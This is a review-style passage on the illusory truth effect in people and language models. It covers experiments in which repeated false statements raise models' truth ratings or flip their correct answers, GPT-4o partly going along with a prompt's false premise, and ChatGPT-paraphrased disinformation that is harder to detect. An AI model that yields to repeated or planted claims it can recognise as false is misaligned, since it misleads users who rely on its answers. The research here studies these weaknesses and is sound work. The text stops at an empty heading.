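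Both accounts predict that a repeated statement will seem truer, and both can explain why some of this effect spreads to similar statements, which share words and links with the original. Their predictions differ for contradictions. Suppose someone reads that Aldmoor Instruments dates from 1968 and later reads that it dates from 1974. Because most of the words are the same, the second sentence should be slightly easier to process than one about an unfamiliar firm. That ease alone should make the 1974 date more believable. Under the referential theory, the second sentence should seem less true because it conflicts with the link between Aldmoor and 1968.

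Colour matters to this dispute because printing "Osorno is in Chile" in a darker shade adds no link between Osorno and Chile. A reliable contrast effect would therefore show that ease of reading affects belief in a way the referential theory cannot explain. If Aktepe and Heck are right to doubt the effect, the fluency account loses some of its most direct support, and the repetition effect could depend more on links in memory than psychologists used to assume.

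Judging a statement's truth at first sight protects people from the illusory truth effect. They have to read the statement to judge it, so they should find it about as easy the second time as people who only read it. Ease alone therefore cannot explain the protection, unless people set the feeling of ease aside when they recall their verdict, as Bell and colleagues suggest.

### Training people to treat ease as a sign of falsehood

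Reber and Unkelbach consider the possibility that people evolved to take ease of processing as a sign of truth, perhaps because easy processing feels good or because people favour information that takes little effort to process. Unkelbach, drawing on experiments he published in 2007, argues instead that people learn the connection.

In a training phase, he showed participants statements they already knew to be true or false, some in high contrast and some in low. In one condition, the easy-to-read statements were all true ("A day has 24 hours") and the hard-to-read ones all false ("Aluminium is heavier than gold"). In the other condition, he reversed this pairing. Participants then judged the truth of statements they could not check, such as one about whether cactuses can reproduce without fertilisation.

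People trained to associate easy reading with truth judged easy-to-read statements true more often than hard-to-read ones, while people trained to associate it with falsehood did the opposite. The reversal also appeared when Unkelbach used print contrast in the training and repetition in the test. People who had learned that clearly printed statements were false became more inclined to reject statements they had seen before. They seemed to have learned something about ease of processing in general.

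That last result is important because it links contrast to repetition, but it has not replicated. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* reports two experiments. In the first, people were harder to retrain when the training used repetition than when it used contrast. In the second, the reversal that people learned with contrast did not carry over to repetition. The ease of reading a repeated statement may differ from the ease of reading a clearly printed one, or people may hold a firmer belief about what repetition means. Either way, experiments on colour are a weaker guide to the repetition effect.

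The training shows that the link between ease and truth is flexible, but not that people first learned it from experience, because a laboratory lesson could also temporarily override an inborn tendency. Reber and Unkelbach think participants learn a rule for the setting they are in, and compare them to experienced readers of murder mysteries, who know that the obvious suspect is never the murderer. Those readers don't then distrust every obvious explanation in daily life.

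People's existing beliefs about familiar claims have a similar influence. Skurnik and colleagues (2000) found that people who thought most familiar statements were false treated familiarity as a sign of falsehood. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can raise ratings of both how true and how fake information is. If ease worked only by making information pleasant, repeated items should have seemed less fake. The paper takes the result as support for an ecological account, in which people interpret the effects of repetition according to what usually accompanies repetition in their surroundings.

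### When ease is evidence of truth

If people learn to trust ease because it usually accompanies truth, then trusting it might be reasonable. Bayes' rule gives the condition:

*P*(true | easy)/*P*(false | easy) = [*P*(easy | true)/*P*(easy | false)] · [*P*(true)/*P*(false)].

The last ratio is the odds that a statement is true before anyone considers how easy it is to process. Only the ratio in front of it determines how ease changes those odds. Ease is evidence of truth if true statements are easy to process more often than false ones, evidence of falsehood if they are easy less often, and no evidence if both are easy equally often.

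Suppose a reader sees 1,000 claims about when companies were founded, of which 500 are true. If 60% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones are easy to process, there are 300 easy true claims and 200 easy false ones. An easy claim is then true 60% of the time, compared with 50% for all claims, so the reader benefits from giving some weight to ease. Now suppose that several companies have advertised flattering but false dates, and that 40% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones are easy to process. There are then 200 easy true claims and 300 easy false ones, so only 40% of the easy claims are true and giving weight to ease misleads the reader.

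Reber and Unkelbach give two reasons to expect that easily processed statements tend to be true. First, a fact such as the height of the Cheops pyramid has one correct value and countless incorrect ones, so people should meet the correct value more often than any one of the others, unless a particular error becomes established. Second, true statements fit together, and words that fit together are easier to process. They accept that advertisers and political campaigns can exploit people's trust in easily processed statements by repeating false claims, and that people may forget that a source was untrustworthy before they forget what it said.

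Reber and Unkelbach's formal argument covers only statements a person has met before, and does not use these reasons. It assumes that true and false statements become equally easy to process. The ratio that multiplies the odds is then exactly 1, so the chance that an easy statement is true equals the share of true statements among those the person has met. They think this share is well above half, because people mostly say what they believe and encyclopedias contain few errors. They conclude that relying on ease is justified as long as the share is above 50%.

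In one worked example, 90 of 100 statements are true, and people call 60% of the 100 true because they are easy to process. The 60% comes from an experiment in which 71 students judged 58.7% of the statements they had seen before to be true. At that rate, people accept 54 of the 90 true statements and reject 4 of the 10 false ones, so they make 58 correct judgments, compared with the 50 they would make by calling half of the statements true.

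But in this example, ease doesn't help people tell true statements from false ones. Someone who ignored the statements and answered "true" at random 60% of the time would also expect 58 correct answers, and someone who always answered "true" would get 90. The calculation is a reason to trust most of what one hears, and ease helps only because it makes people answer "true" more often when most statements are true. If half of the statements had been false, as in the experiment with the 71 students, the same habit would have produced 50 correct answers on average.

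Ease of processing can be strong evidence that a statement is true even when most easy statements are false, as in an example that Reber and Unkelbach credit to a reviewer. Suppose that only one in 1,000 of all possible statements is true, and that a person finds a third of the true statements easy to process but only one in 1,000 of the false ones. Ease then multiplies the odds that a statement is true by about 333, so the person should give it a great deal of weight. Yet only about one easy statement in four is true, because so few statements were true to begin with, so the person should still disbelieve most of them.

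In five experiments with 712 participants, Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues (2021, *Truth feels easy*) tested whether true information is easier to process. People found true statements and calculations easier to read than false ones. A preregistered repeat of the first experiment, with a large sample, found this difference only when people knew whether the statements were true. Information was easier to process when people believed it was true, but ease is of little use as a clue to people who already know the answer.

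This is a problem for the advice to trust ease when judging an unfamiliar claim, but it does not rule out a benefit from repetition. Nahon and colleagues measured how easy statements were to read, whereas the ease that comes from repetition depends on which claims a person encounters repeatedly, and this varies with what they read. Reber and Unkelbach found little research that measures which claims people encounter repeatedly.

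## Models asked to rate repeated statements

Most experiments on people measure only whether repetition raises ratings of truth, so they cannot show whether a rise is specific to truth or is a mere exposure effect that raises other ratings too. The distinction matters even more for language models, because a model might give a higher number on any scale to text it has already processed. Suppose a model reads five times that Aldmoor Instruments dates from 1968. If it then rates the claim as truer, but also as more important, more interesting and more cheerful, its ratings are weak evidence of belief.

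To test for illusory truth, researchers collect ratings of repeated and new statements for truth, interest, importance and sentiment (how sad or cheerful a statement is). They count the effect as illusory truth only if repetition raises truth ratings more than it raises the others.

### People and GPT-3 in the same experiment

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, ran the same experiment on 1,000 people and on 1,000 participants simulated by text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They wrote about 200 statements and kept 100 that varied widely on four rating scales, each from 1 to 6. The statements they kept included "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches" and "Death Metal is very popular in Finland".

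Each participant rated 32 statements in an exposure phase and 32 in a test phase. Sixteen statements appeared in both phases, one for each combination of first and second rating scale. For example, a participant might rate one statement for interest and later for truth, and rate another for truth both times. Human participants typically finished in about ten minutes, so the experiment measured the effect with almost no delay between exposure and test.

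The model needed a different kind of exposure phase because it retains nothing from one prompt to the next. Griffin and colleagues opened the second prompt with a recap, followed by the statements for the test. In the recap they told the model, for example, that it had earlier rated the interest of "Most frogs are green" as "quite uninteresting". They had considered training the model further on the statements, but thought this would resemble learning facts at school more than reading a list in an experiment. They had also considered leaving the whole first exchange in the context, but the model gave reliable ratings only if it wrote out each statement beside its rating, so it would have seen the statements more often than people did.

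To measure the effect, Griffin and colleagues fitted a straight line:

*r*′ = *r* + offset + tilt × (*r* − 3.5).

Here *r* is a statement's average rating when it is new, *r*′ is its average rating after exposure, and 3.5 is the middle of the scale. The offset is the predicted change for a statement with *r* = 3.5. The tilt shows how the change depends on the original rating. If the tilt is zero, exposure raises every rating equally, and if it is negative, statements that already seem true gain less.

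For truth ratings after exposure on a different scale, the offset was 0.26 and the tilt −0.15 for people, compared with 0.54 and −0.18 for the model. A new statement with an average rating of 2 should gain about 0.49 points among people (0.26 + 0.15 × 1.5) and 0.81 in the model, while one with an average rating of 5 should gain only 0.04 and 0.27. Part of a negative tilt can arise without a psychological effect, because a rating near 6 has little room to rise and random error makes extreme averages drift back towards the middle. Neither of these would produce a positive offset at the midpoint.

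The other three scales showed no such rise. The table gives the offsets with 95% confidence intervals, which Griffin and colleagues widened to allow for the number of tests.

| Scale at the test | People | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.39) | 0.54 (0.22 to 0.95) |
| Interest | −0.03 (−0.29 to 0.21) | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.04) |
| Sentiment | −0.04 (−0.16 to 0.08) | 0.03 (−0.12 to 0.20) |
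| Importance | −0.11 (−0.27 to 0.08) | 0.00 (−0.17 to 0.20) |

Griffin and colleagues tested each offset against zero, which is weaker than showing that truth ratings rose more than the others. For the model, though, the whole interval for truth lies just above the other three. People's intervals for truth and interest overlap, so the larger rise in truth ratings is at least as clear in the model as in people.

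The match is more striking because the model and the people often rated the same statements differently. People gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 2.0, while the model gave it 6.0, the maximum. The model's boost also varied much more from statement to statement than the people's did. Griffin and colleagues warn that another list of statements might give a different result.

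### What the recap contributes

Rating a statement for truth both times removed the effect, leaving an offset of −0.07 for people and 0.00 for the model. This fits the finding that people who judge a claim's truth when they first see it are less prone to the effect later.

The model's result is only weak evidence that repetition doesn't raise its truth ratings, because the confidence interval, −0.36 to 0.44, includes boosts larger than the 0.26 found in people. The recap also stated the model's earlier truth rating, and a model that simply copied that number would show no change. People had to remember their earlier answers, or at least the impression behind them. An experiment could distinguish copying from the absence of a repetition effect by listing the earlier statements in the recap without their ratings.

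Copying cannot explain the boost after exposure on a different scale, because the recap contained no truth rating to copy. But other content in the recap could still affect the model's rating. For example, a line recording that someone found a claim "very interesting" might make the claim seem more like a real fact. Griffin and colleagues pooled the three kinds of exposure, so their published estimates do not show whether the boost depended on the earlier rating.

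### Was text-davinci-003 trained on human feedback?

Griffin and colleagues describe text-davinci-003 as trained purely on language data, without further training using human feedback. If that were right, their experiment would show the effect in a base model, which is trained only to predict text.

OpenAI's documentation suggests otherwise. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced the InstructGPT models, which the company trained "with humans in the loop" and made the default on its API. Yutong, in an answer on Microsoft's support site, quotes OpenAI's index of its models, which lists text-davinci-003 as an improvement on text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* refers to the same index and describes how text-davinci-003 was trained. Human graders compared outputs, and OpenAI trained a second model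 to predict their preferences, then trained text-davinci-003 to produce outputs that the second model scored highly.

Text-davinci-003 was therefore a tuned model, and its boost may come partly or wholly from that later training.

### Four newer models reading a news feed

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, put the same question to four newer models. They did so because researchers now use language models to simulate social media users, and a simulation of how misinformation spreads could be misleading if the models respond to repetition differently from people.

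Bouleimen and colleagues told each model that it was a Twitter user and showed it five feeds, one after another, with four tweets in each. For each tweet, the model could reshare, comment or do nothing. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 tweets appeared once each. In the same session, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7.

The study used 100 statements supplied by Griffin and colleagues, about two-thirds of them false. Each statement was in turn the repeated one, in ten different sets of feeds, and each session ran three times. Three of the models also ran at two temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token), but temperature made almost no difference. With four scales, this produced 336,000 ratings.

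The table gives the average rating of repeated statements minus that of new ones. The last row, calculated from the others, is the change in truth ratings minus the average change on the other three scales.

| Scale | Gemma-3-4b | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.977 | +1.012 | +0.097 | −0.041 |
| Importance | +0.607 | +1.184 | −0.149 | +0.003 |
| Interest | +0.083 | +0.534 | −0.107 | −0.256 |
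| Sentiment | +0.699 | +0.380 | −0.322 | −0.080 |
| Truth minus average of the rest | +0.51 | +0.31 | +0.29 | +0.07 |

Gemma's average truth rating rose from 3.82, just below "uncertain", to 4.79, close to "possibly true". Bouleimen and colleagues classify this as illusory truth because truth rose more than any other rating. Qwen's truth ratings rose slightly more than Gemma's, but its importance ratings rose even more, so they classify the result as mere exposure. They see a small illusory truth effect in Llama, whose other ratings fell, and no effect on truth in GPT-5-nano.

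### Is Qwen's boost really mere exposure?

Qwen is labeled as showing mere exposure only because its truth boost was 0.17 points smaller than its importance boost. Its truth boost was still 0.48 points larger than its interest boost and 0.63 larger than its sentiment boost. Bouleimen and colleagues define mere exposure as a uniform rise on every scale, but Qwen's boosts were far from uniform, ranging from 0.38 to 1.18 points. If the test compares the truth boost with the average boost on the other scales, Qwen's exceeds that average by about as much as Llama's does.

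Importance ratings are also hard to interpret because a claim may seem more important when it seems true. A false report of a company's founding date, for example, is hardly worth knowing. Illusory truth could therefore cause some of the rise in importance ratings. However, neither people nor the model rated repeated statements as more important in the experiment by Griffin and colleagues, so the link between perceived truth and importance cannot be strong everywhere.

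Gemma's label is also less certain than it seems. Bouleimen and colleagues also fitted the line with offset and tilt, using 4 as the midpoint of their scale. The offsets at the higher temperature were as follows.

| Scale | Gemma-3-4b | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.868 | 0.910 |
| Importance | 0.882 | 1.003 |
| Interest | 0.348 | 0.642 |
| Sentiment | 0.593 | 0.451 |

Repetition has much the same effect on both models when a statement would otherwise get a neutral rating. It raises ratings of truth and importance by nearly the same amount, and ratings of interest and sentiment by less.

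Gemma's average boost was larger for truth than for importance mostly because its truth ratings started lower. At this temperature, it gave new statements an average of 4.52 for importance and 3.78 for truth, and its tilts were −0.550 and −0.365. The line therefore predicts an average rise of 0.882 − 0.550 × 0.52, or about 0.60, for importance and 0.868 + 0.365 × 0.22, or about 0.95, for truth. The observed averages were 0.58 and 0.96. The gap could have shrunk or reversed with statements that Gemma initially rated less important.

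The results for opinion statements favour the original labels. Ten of the 100 statements are opinions or otherwise hard to call true or false, such as "Money can buy happiness". On these, repetition did not reliably change Gemma's truth ratings, but it raised Qwen's by 0.50. A boost that appears only on statements that can be true or false looks more like belief. But ten statements are a small sample, and Gemma's sentiment ratings rose on them by 0.73.

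In both models, repetition raised all four ratings, and the increase for truth was among the largest. This differs from the pattern in people and in text-davinci-003, where only the truth rating rose.

### How precise the estimates are

The number of ratings makes the results look more certain than they are. Bouleimen and colleagues found that a model gave practically identical answers each time they repeated a session, so two of every three runs added almost no information.

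Their main analysis also allows some statements to get higher ratings than others, but assumes that repetition changes every statement's rating equally within each model and scale. It gives Llama's truth boost of +0.097 a standard error of about 0.028. Their separate analysis of averages for the 100 statements treats variation between statements as uncertainty, and its standard errors are around four times as large. With an error of that size, chance could explain Llama's average boost.

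Repetition raises Llama's truth ratings more clearly for statements near the middle of the scale, by about 0.26 points. But its average rating for new statements was 4.60, and statements with higher initial ratings gained less. Whether repetition affects Llama's ratings depends partly on which statements it rates.

The result for GPT-5-nano is firmer. It rated claims repeated five times no truer than new ones, with an offset for truth of −0.063 and a confidence interval from −0.147 to 0.020. That interval rules out a boost anywhere near the 0.26 that Griffin and colleagues found in people, even allowing for the slightly longer scale.

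The surrounding tweets also affected ratings. Differences between sets of feeds accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, about as much as differences between statements. Repetition, model and scale together accounted for 6.4%. A claim's rating can therefore depend heavily on what else the model has read, and other filler tweets might give somewhat different boosts.

### Other ways to produce the same ratings

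The news feed instructions required the models to reshare or comment on at least one tweet, and their choices stayed in the context. Bouleimen and colleagues print one session in which the repeated statement was that a small number of women can see more colours. The model ignored it in the first three feeds, reshared it in the last two, and then rated it "possibly true". A language model continues the text before it, and a user who has shared a claim twice would probably call it true. Part of the boost could therefore come from the model staying consistent with its own earlier actions.

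Having the models read the tweets without responding would test this. Bouleimen and colleagues could also compare repeated statements that a model reshared with those it ignored, although a model may reshare claims because it already finds them plausible.

The comparison also includes only statements that appeared five times and statements that had not appeared at all, so it cannot show whether the boost needs repetition or whether one appearance is enough. In people, the first showing produces about as much of the effect as the next eight combined.

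A broader objection to both experiments is that the model may be imitating human respondents. Griffin and colleagues proposed using language models to study influence much as biologists use mice to study drugs, and their prompts resemble a partly completed questionnaire. A model that has learned how people complete such questionnaires could reproduce the human pattern without any counterpart of familiarity or ease. They call this a "parrot" explanation, meaning that the model mimics traces of influence on people in its training text. They also allow for a mechanism inside the model that detects whether a statement has appeared before and makes the model more likely to answer "true". Both explanations predict the same ratings, so researchers cannot distinguish them from ratings alone.

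The instruction to be a Twitter user also makes the ratings harder to interpret. Gemma's ratings might reflect what it would itself state as fact, or they might imitate those of someone who spends the day sharing posts. Bouleimen and colleagues asked the models how true they perceived each statement to be, but did not tell them to drop the role first. Running the rating task with and without the role would show how much it affects the ratings. The human pattern is useful for simulating social media whatever its cause, but the cause matters a great deal to someone who wants a model to check facts.

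All four newer models are small. Three have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano is the smallest version of GPT-5. Bouleimen and colleagues chose small models because simulations with many users need fast ones. After a pilot, they dropped two Mistral models because they did not follow the format well enough, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 because its reasoning ran past the length limit.

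Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that training decisions shape the effect more than size does. The results are consistent with this, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen showed a large boost and the 8-billion-parameter Llama showed hardly any. But each of the four models comes from a different developer and differs from the others in size, training data and tuning. Comparing several sizes of one model would be a better test.

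### More copies and longer texts

Fastowski and Kasneci (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, measured changes in belief without ratings, by counting how often false statements made models stop answering correctly. They first selected trivia questions that each model could answer. They then repeated a relevant false statement, such as "Alfred Hitchcock directed 2001: A Space Odyssey", one, two, five or ten times before asking each question again. The table shows the percentage of answers that remained correct.

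| Copies of the false statement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7 | 92.1 | 75.9 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.2 | 78.1 | 64.2 | 59.2 | 57.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0 | 51.6 | 35.2 | 28.7 | 26.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 82.9 | 35.9 | 23.1 | 18.2 | 15.8 |

These results include the intermediate step that the news feed lacks. In three of the models, the first copy caused the largest drop and each later copy added less, somewhat like the flattening curve in people. GPT-4o, however, lost 7 percentage points to the first copy and 16 to the second. It may have treated one false statement as a mistake and two as a hint about the answer the user wanted, but the experiment did not test this.

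Some of the drop in GPT-4o's score came from having any extra text in the prompt. One unrelated sentence lowered the score to 95.8%, a drop almost half as large as the one caused by a single false statement. Fastowski and Kasneci don't report the same comparison for ten unrelated sentences, so it is unknown how much of the later losses came from distraction.

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 held up better than Mistral and Llama in this experiment. But when given ten copies of a false statement, GPT-4o missed 30% of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, and GPT-3.5 missed 41%. Bouleimen and colleagues nonetheless describe both models as resilient and liken the result to their own finding for GPT-5-nano.

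Telling the models to give the answer they believed to be factually correct helped to some extent. With this instruction, GPT-4o kept 81.0% of its answers after ten copies, up from 68.7%, while Llama improved by only two points. This suggests that GPT-4o had partly been going along with the prompt while still able to produce the right answer. Going along with a prompt differs from mistaking familiarity for truth, though both lead to the same wrong answer.

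Fastowski and Kasneci also report that the models grew more certain of their wrong answers as the number of copies increased, based on the probabilities of the tokens in each answer. But the averages compare different sets of questions, because the models answered many questions correctly after one copy and wrongly after ten. The rise therefore may not mean that repetition strengthened a false answer.

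Other experiments expose models to arguments. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, gave them a task that filled the context, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated views. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 had changed 27.2% of its stated views and GPT-5 had changed 13.5%.

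Bouleimen and colleagues note that the large shift in GPT-5 does not fit with the lack of an effect in GPT-5-nano. The two findings can easily both be right. A debate supplies reasons, and good reasons should change some answers. The debates also covered questions on which different models often disagree, and a model is more likely to change its answer to these than to a question of settled fact. GPT-5-nano is also smaller than GPT-5.

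One analysis by Geng and colleagues comes closer to separating the effect of information from that of exposure. They replaced the sentences most relevant to each political question with a redaction mark and had the models read the resulting text. On a selection of conservative texts and questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full texts, and the same percentage when the 200 most relevant sentences were redacted. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's general framing influences the models more than specific information does.

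But the ten most relevant sentences on their own changed 77% of Grok 4's answers, and the 200 most relevant changed 90%. Either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text was therefore enough to change Grok 4's answers. By contrast, removing the 200 sentences reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's share of changed answers from 17% to 7%, although with 30 answers in each condition that is a drop from five to two. Even the redacted texts still contained arguments for a political outlook, so none of these conditions tested exposure without reasons.

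Geng and colleagues also measured actions. In the two experiments with truth ratings, the only action measured was which tweets models chose to share. Geng and colleagues gave models tasks in which choosing one tool or another implied a position on the question. After the debates, GPT-5 changed 40.6% of these choices, a smaller share than for its stated views. After doing its own web research on political topics, it changed 1.7% of its stated views and 9.9% of its choices. Changes in a model's stated views can therefore overstate or understate how much its reading affects its actions.

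## Repetition and independent agreement

It is a mistake for people or models to believe a claim more after a second report only if that report adds no evidence. A second page dating Aldmoor Instruments to 1968 adds none if it is a reprint of the first, but it does add evidence if its author looked the year up in the company's records.

### What a second report is worth

Suppose again that 1968 and 1974 are the only possible years, that they are equally likely at first, and that an author who does their own research is right 70% of the time. After one report of 1968, the reader should be 70% sure of that year. A second, independent report of 1968 multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, which raises the probability to about 84.5%, while a copy of the first report leaves it at 70%.

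Often the reader can't tell which kind of report the second one is. Let *r* be the chance that an independent report is right and *c* the chance that the second report is a copy. The odds for 1968 after two reports of it are then

[*c* · *r* + (1 − *c*) · *r*²] / [*c* · (1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*) · (1 − *r*)²].

The top line is the probability of two reports of 1968 if that year is right, and the bottom line is the probability if it is wrong. With *r* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.5, the odds that 1968 is right are 0.595/0.195, or about 3.05, which is a probability of 0.75.

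| Chance that the second report is a copy | 0% | 20% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that 1968 is right | 0.845 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The value at 50% is a little below the midpoint between 0.70 and 0.845 because agreement is evidence of copying. A copy always agrees with its original, while two independent reports agree only 58% of the time here, so seeing the reports agree raises the chance that one is a copy from 50% to 63%.

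It is therefore reasonable to give repetition some weight when its origin is unknown. Someone who goes from 70% to 75% sure of 1968 after finding a second page that gives the same year, but whose source is unknown, has made no mistake, though they would be wrong to become more confident because of a report they knew was a copy.

Independent agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. If there are ten equally likely wrong years instead of one, two researchers who both make a mistake will rarely pick the same year. Two independent reports of 1968 then make that year 98% likely to be correct, while a report and its copy still make it only 70% likely. This assumes that the researchers' mistakes are unrelated. If both relied on the same outdated business directory, they could easily make the same mistake.

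A known copy can also provide some evidence if the person who copied it was more likely to copy true claims than false ones. Suppose an editor reprints 60% of the true reports that reach her and 40% of the false ones. Her decision to reprint a report multiplies the odds that it is true by 1.5, which raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.78. A copy provides no evidence only if true and false claims were equally likely to be copied.

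### One voice repeated

In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) tested whether people distinguish one person speaking three times from three people speaking once each. They showed 177 students comments supposedly drawn at random from a focus group of five New Jersey homeowners. Some students read one comment from a man called Jim in favour of preserving open space. Others read three such comments, either all from Jim or one each from Jim, Mark and John. The students then estimated how much support the idea had.

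| Estimate | One comment | Three from Jim | Three from three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support in the focus group (1 to 7) | 4.66 | 5.43 | 6.22 |
| Support among all homeowners (1 to 7) | 4.57 | 4.88 | 5.35 |
| Share of homeowners in favour | 57% | 66% | 72% |

Weaver and colleagues say that, across their studies, one person's repetition had on average 90% of the influence of three people. That figure seems to compare the ratings themselves. By the same method, Jim's single comment had 75% of the influence of three people on the focus-group estimate (4.66/6.22). It is fairer to compare the increases over a single comment, and Jim's repetition produced between 40% and 60% of the increase that three people did. In a smaller experiment with 60 participants, one person's repetition had about as much influence as three people.

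Jim's repetition might reasonably suggest wider agreement, since people may repeat themselves because they know that others agree. His three comments were also worded differently. To rule out both explanations, Weaver and colleagues gave 305 students an email from one member of an invented Belgian political party. Some saw the message once and others saw it printed three times, as if the email program had duplicated it. The extra copies raised the average estimate of agreement within the party from 38% to 44%. The result held among the 271 students who correctly reported that the message had one author and that any repeats were identical.

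This is the clearest evidence that people count copies even when they know they are copies. But the effect was modest, and the students estimated how popular an opinion was, not whether a claim was true. The two judgments may rise together. According to *Misinformation Distorts Perceived Social Consensus, and Interventions Help Correct It*, seeing false content increases people's belief that others accept it as much as it increases their own belief.

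Weaver and colleagues attribute the effect to familiarity. In another experiment, students who had read Jim's opinion three times were quicker to recognise related words such as "tree" and "nature", which suggests that the topic was more active in their memory. But controlling for this speed reduced the link between repetition and estimated support only from 0.17 to 0.14, leaving most of the effect unexplained.

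Existing knowledge of a group can block the effect, at least briefly. At Princeton, where students generally opposed adding professional schools, one student's repeated comments in favour did not raise participants' immediate estimates of overall support. After participants spent about five minutes reading an unrelated article, the same comments raised the average estimate from 3.55 to 4.37 on a seven-point scale. Weaver and colleagues think participants first corrected for the repetition and then forgot where the familiarity came from. However, comments from three different students also had almost no effect on immediate estimates, so participants seem to have set aside all the comments, even when three students agreed, rather than corrected for one person's repetition.

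### The illusion of consensus

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) measured confidence in a claim itself. Each of their five experiments used 240 participants in three equal groups. In the first, the true-consensus group read four articles predicting that Japan's economy would improve and one predicting it would not, each citing a different expert. The false-consensus group read the same articles, but all four positive ones cited the same expert. The third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

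The table shows how much higher the ratings were than in the third group. The fourth row includes only participants who had said beforehand that agreement between independent sources was more believable.

| Experiment | True consensus | False consensus |
|---|---|---|
| News articles about Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
| Japan again, with a question about sources first | +14 | +11 |
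| Japan again, only those who preferred independent sources | +20 | +14 |
| Reports of a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

In the first three experiments, the two kinds of consensus differed by only 1 to 3 points, which chance could explain. Forgetting doesn't account for these small differences, because participants could generally pick out the experts they had read about. The 6-point difference in the fourth row was not significant either, but it might reflect a real discount for false consensus, since each group had only about 40 people.

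Half of the participants in the fourth experiment said independent sources made a claim more believable, and a third said independence made no difference. Many people may therefore not see repeated use of one expert as an error. They may suppose that four journalists chose the same expert because she was unusually good. Yousif and colleagues tried to weaken this inference by replacing the journalists with students, but they accept that students might also have picked the most persuasive source.

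Selective copying can justify some extra confidence, but it would have to be very informative to justify the results. False consensus would justify as much confidence as true consensus only if each journalist's choice to cite the same expert were as informative as a new expert's opinion. That is possible, but it is a strong assumption to make about a journalist, and an even stronger one about a student writing an essay.

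The bear experiment is easier to interpret. Retelling one student's account adds no new sighting of the bear, and participants discounted the false consensus heavily. People can therefore tell copies from independent reports when the difference is obvious. The discount may not have been complete, though, because false consensus still raised confidence slightly after Yousif and colleagues removed the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings.

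Later work complicates the result. In *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, Pillai and Fazio cite a 2022 study by Connor Desai and colleagues, which found that people were more confident in claims backed by several independent sources than in claims backed by one repeated source. People's response to consensus may therefore depend on how easily they can tell whether the sources worked independently.

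Pillai and Fazio also tested this in the standard experiment on illusory truth. Participants saw true news headlines three times each, scattered among others, then rated their truth from 1 to 6. In one experiment, each headline appeared with a photograph of the person who had shared it. Headlines shared three times by one person averaged 3.81, those shared by three people averaged 3.79, and new headlines averaged 3.66. In another, three differently worded versions of a headline from three people raised belief about as much as three identical ones from one person (3.82 and 3.81, against 3.64 for new headlines).

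These participants could hardly have given much weight to the independence of sources, because they barely remembered how many there were. On average, they thought that 1.92 people had shared the headlines from one person and that 2.11 had shared the headlines from three. Even the third of participants with the best memory for sources rated the two kinds of headline equally true. So the illusory truth effect does not seem to come from mistaking one source for several. Repetition raised belief even though people did not count sources accurately in either case.

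The students in Weaver and colleagues' study saw the comments together on a page, and the participants in Yousif and colleagues' study read articles about one topic in a row, so both groups had a much better chance to notice who agreed with whom. People searching the web may see sources together or at different times. Someone comparing the three Aldmoor pages side by side can spot the reprint, but someone who reads 1968 on three different days probably can't.

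### Paraphrased campaign messages

Identical wording is the easiest sign of a copy to recognise, and a language model can remove it with little effort. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, studied how this affects campaigns that post one message from many accounts, a tactic called CopyPasta. They took messages from two such campaigns on Twitter, one spreading false claims about the 2020 US election and the other about Covid-19, and had ChatGPT reword them. They call the result AIPasta. The paraphrases had 44% more varied vocabulary but nearly the same meaning.

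In a preregistered experiment, 1,200 Americans read posts from both campaigns. Depending on the condition, a set of ten posts included seven that repeated a campaign message word for word (CopyPasta), seven that paraphrased it (AIPasta), or control posts. Compared with the control posts, AIPasta made participants think that more people accepted the campaign's broad false claim. The estimated effect of CopyPasta was about 70% as large and could be due to chance.

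Dash and colleagues directly compared AIPasta (paraphrases) with CopyPasta (exact copies) and found no significant difference. The result is consistent with both creating a slight false impression of agreement. It doesn't show that only paraphrases do so, or that rewording adds to the effect.

Neither kind of message significantly changed belief overall. AIPasta raised belief in the exact claims people had read by an estimated 0.13 points on a six-point scale (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.29). The increase was larger among Republicans than among Democrats, but this came from an exploratory analysis and its confidence interval barely excluded zero. Dash and colleagues suggest they found little effect because participants already thought most of the claims false, and because the test did not mix repeated statements with new ones, as experiments on illusory truth usually do.

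People were clearly less willing to share CopyPasta than the control posts, but they were not reliably less willing to share AIPasta. Paraphrasing could therefore help a campaign spread even if each message is no more persuasive than an exact copy. It also makes the repeated messages harder for software to find.

### Paraphrases and distinct documents in language models

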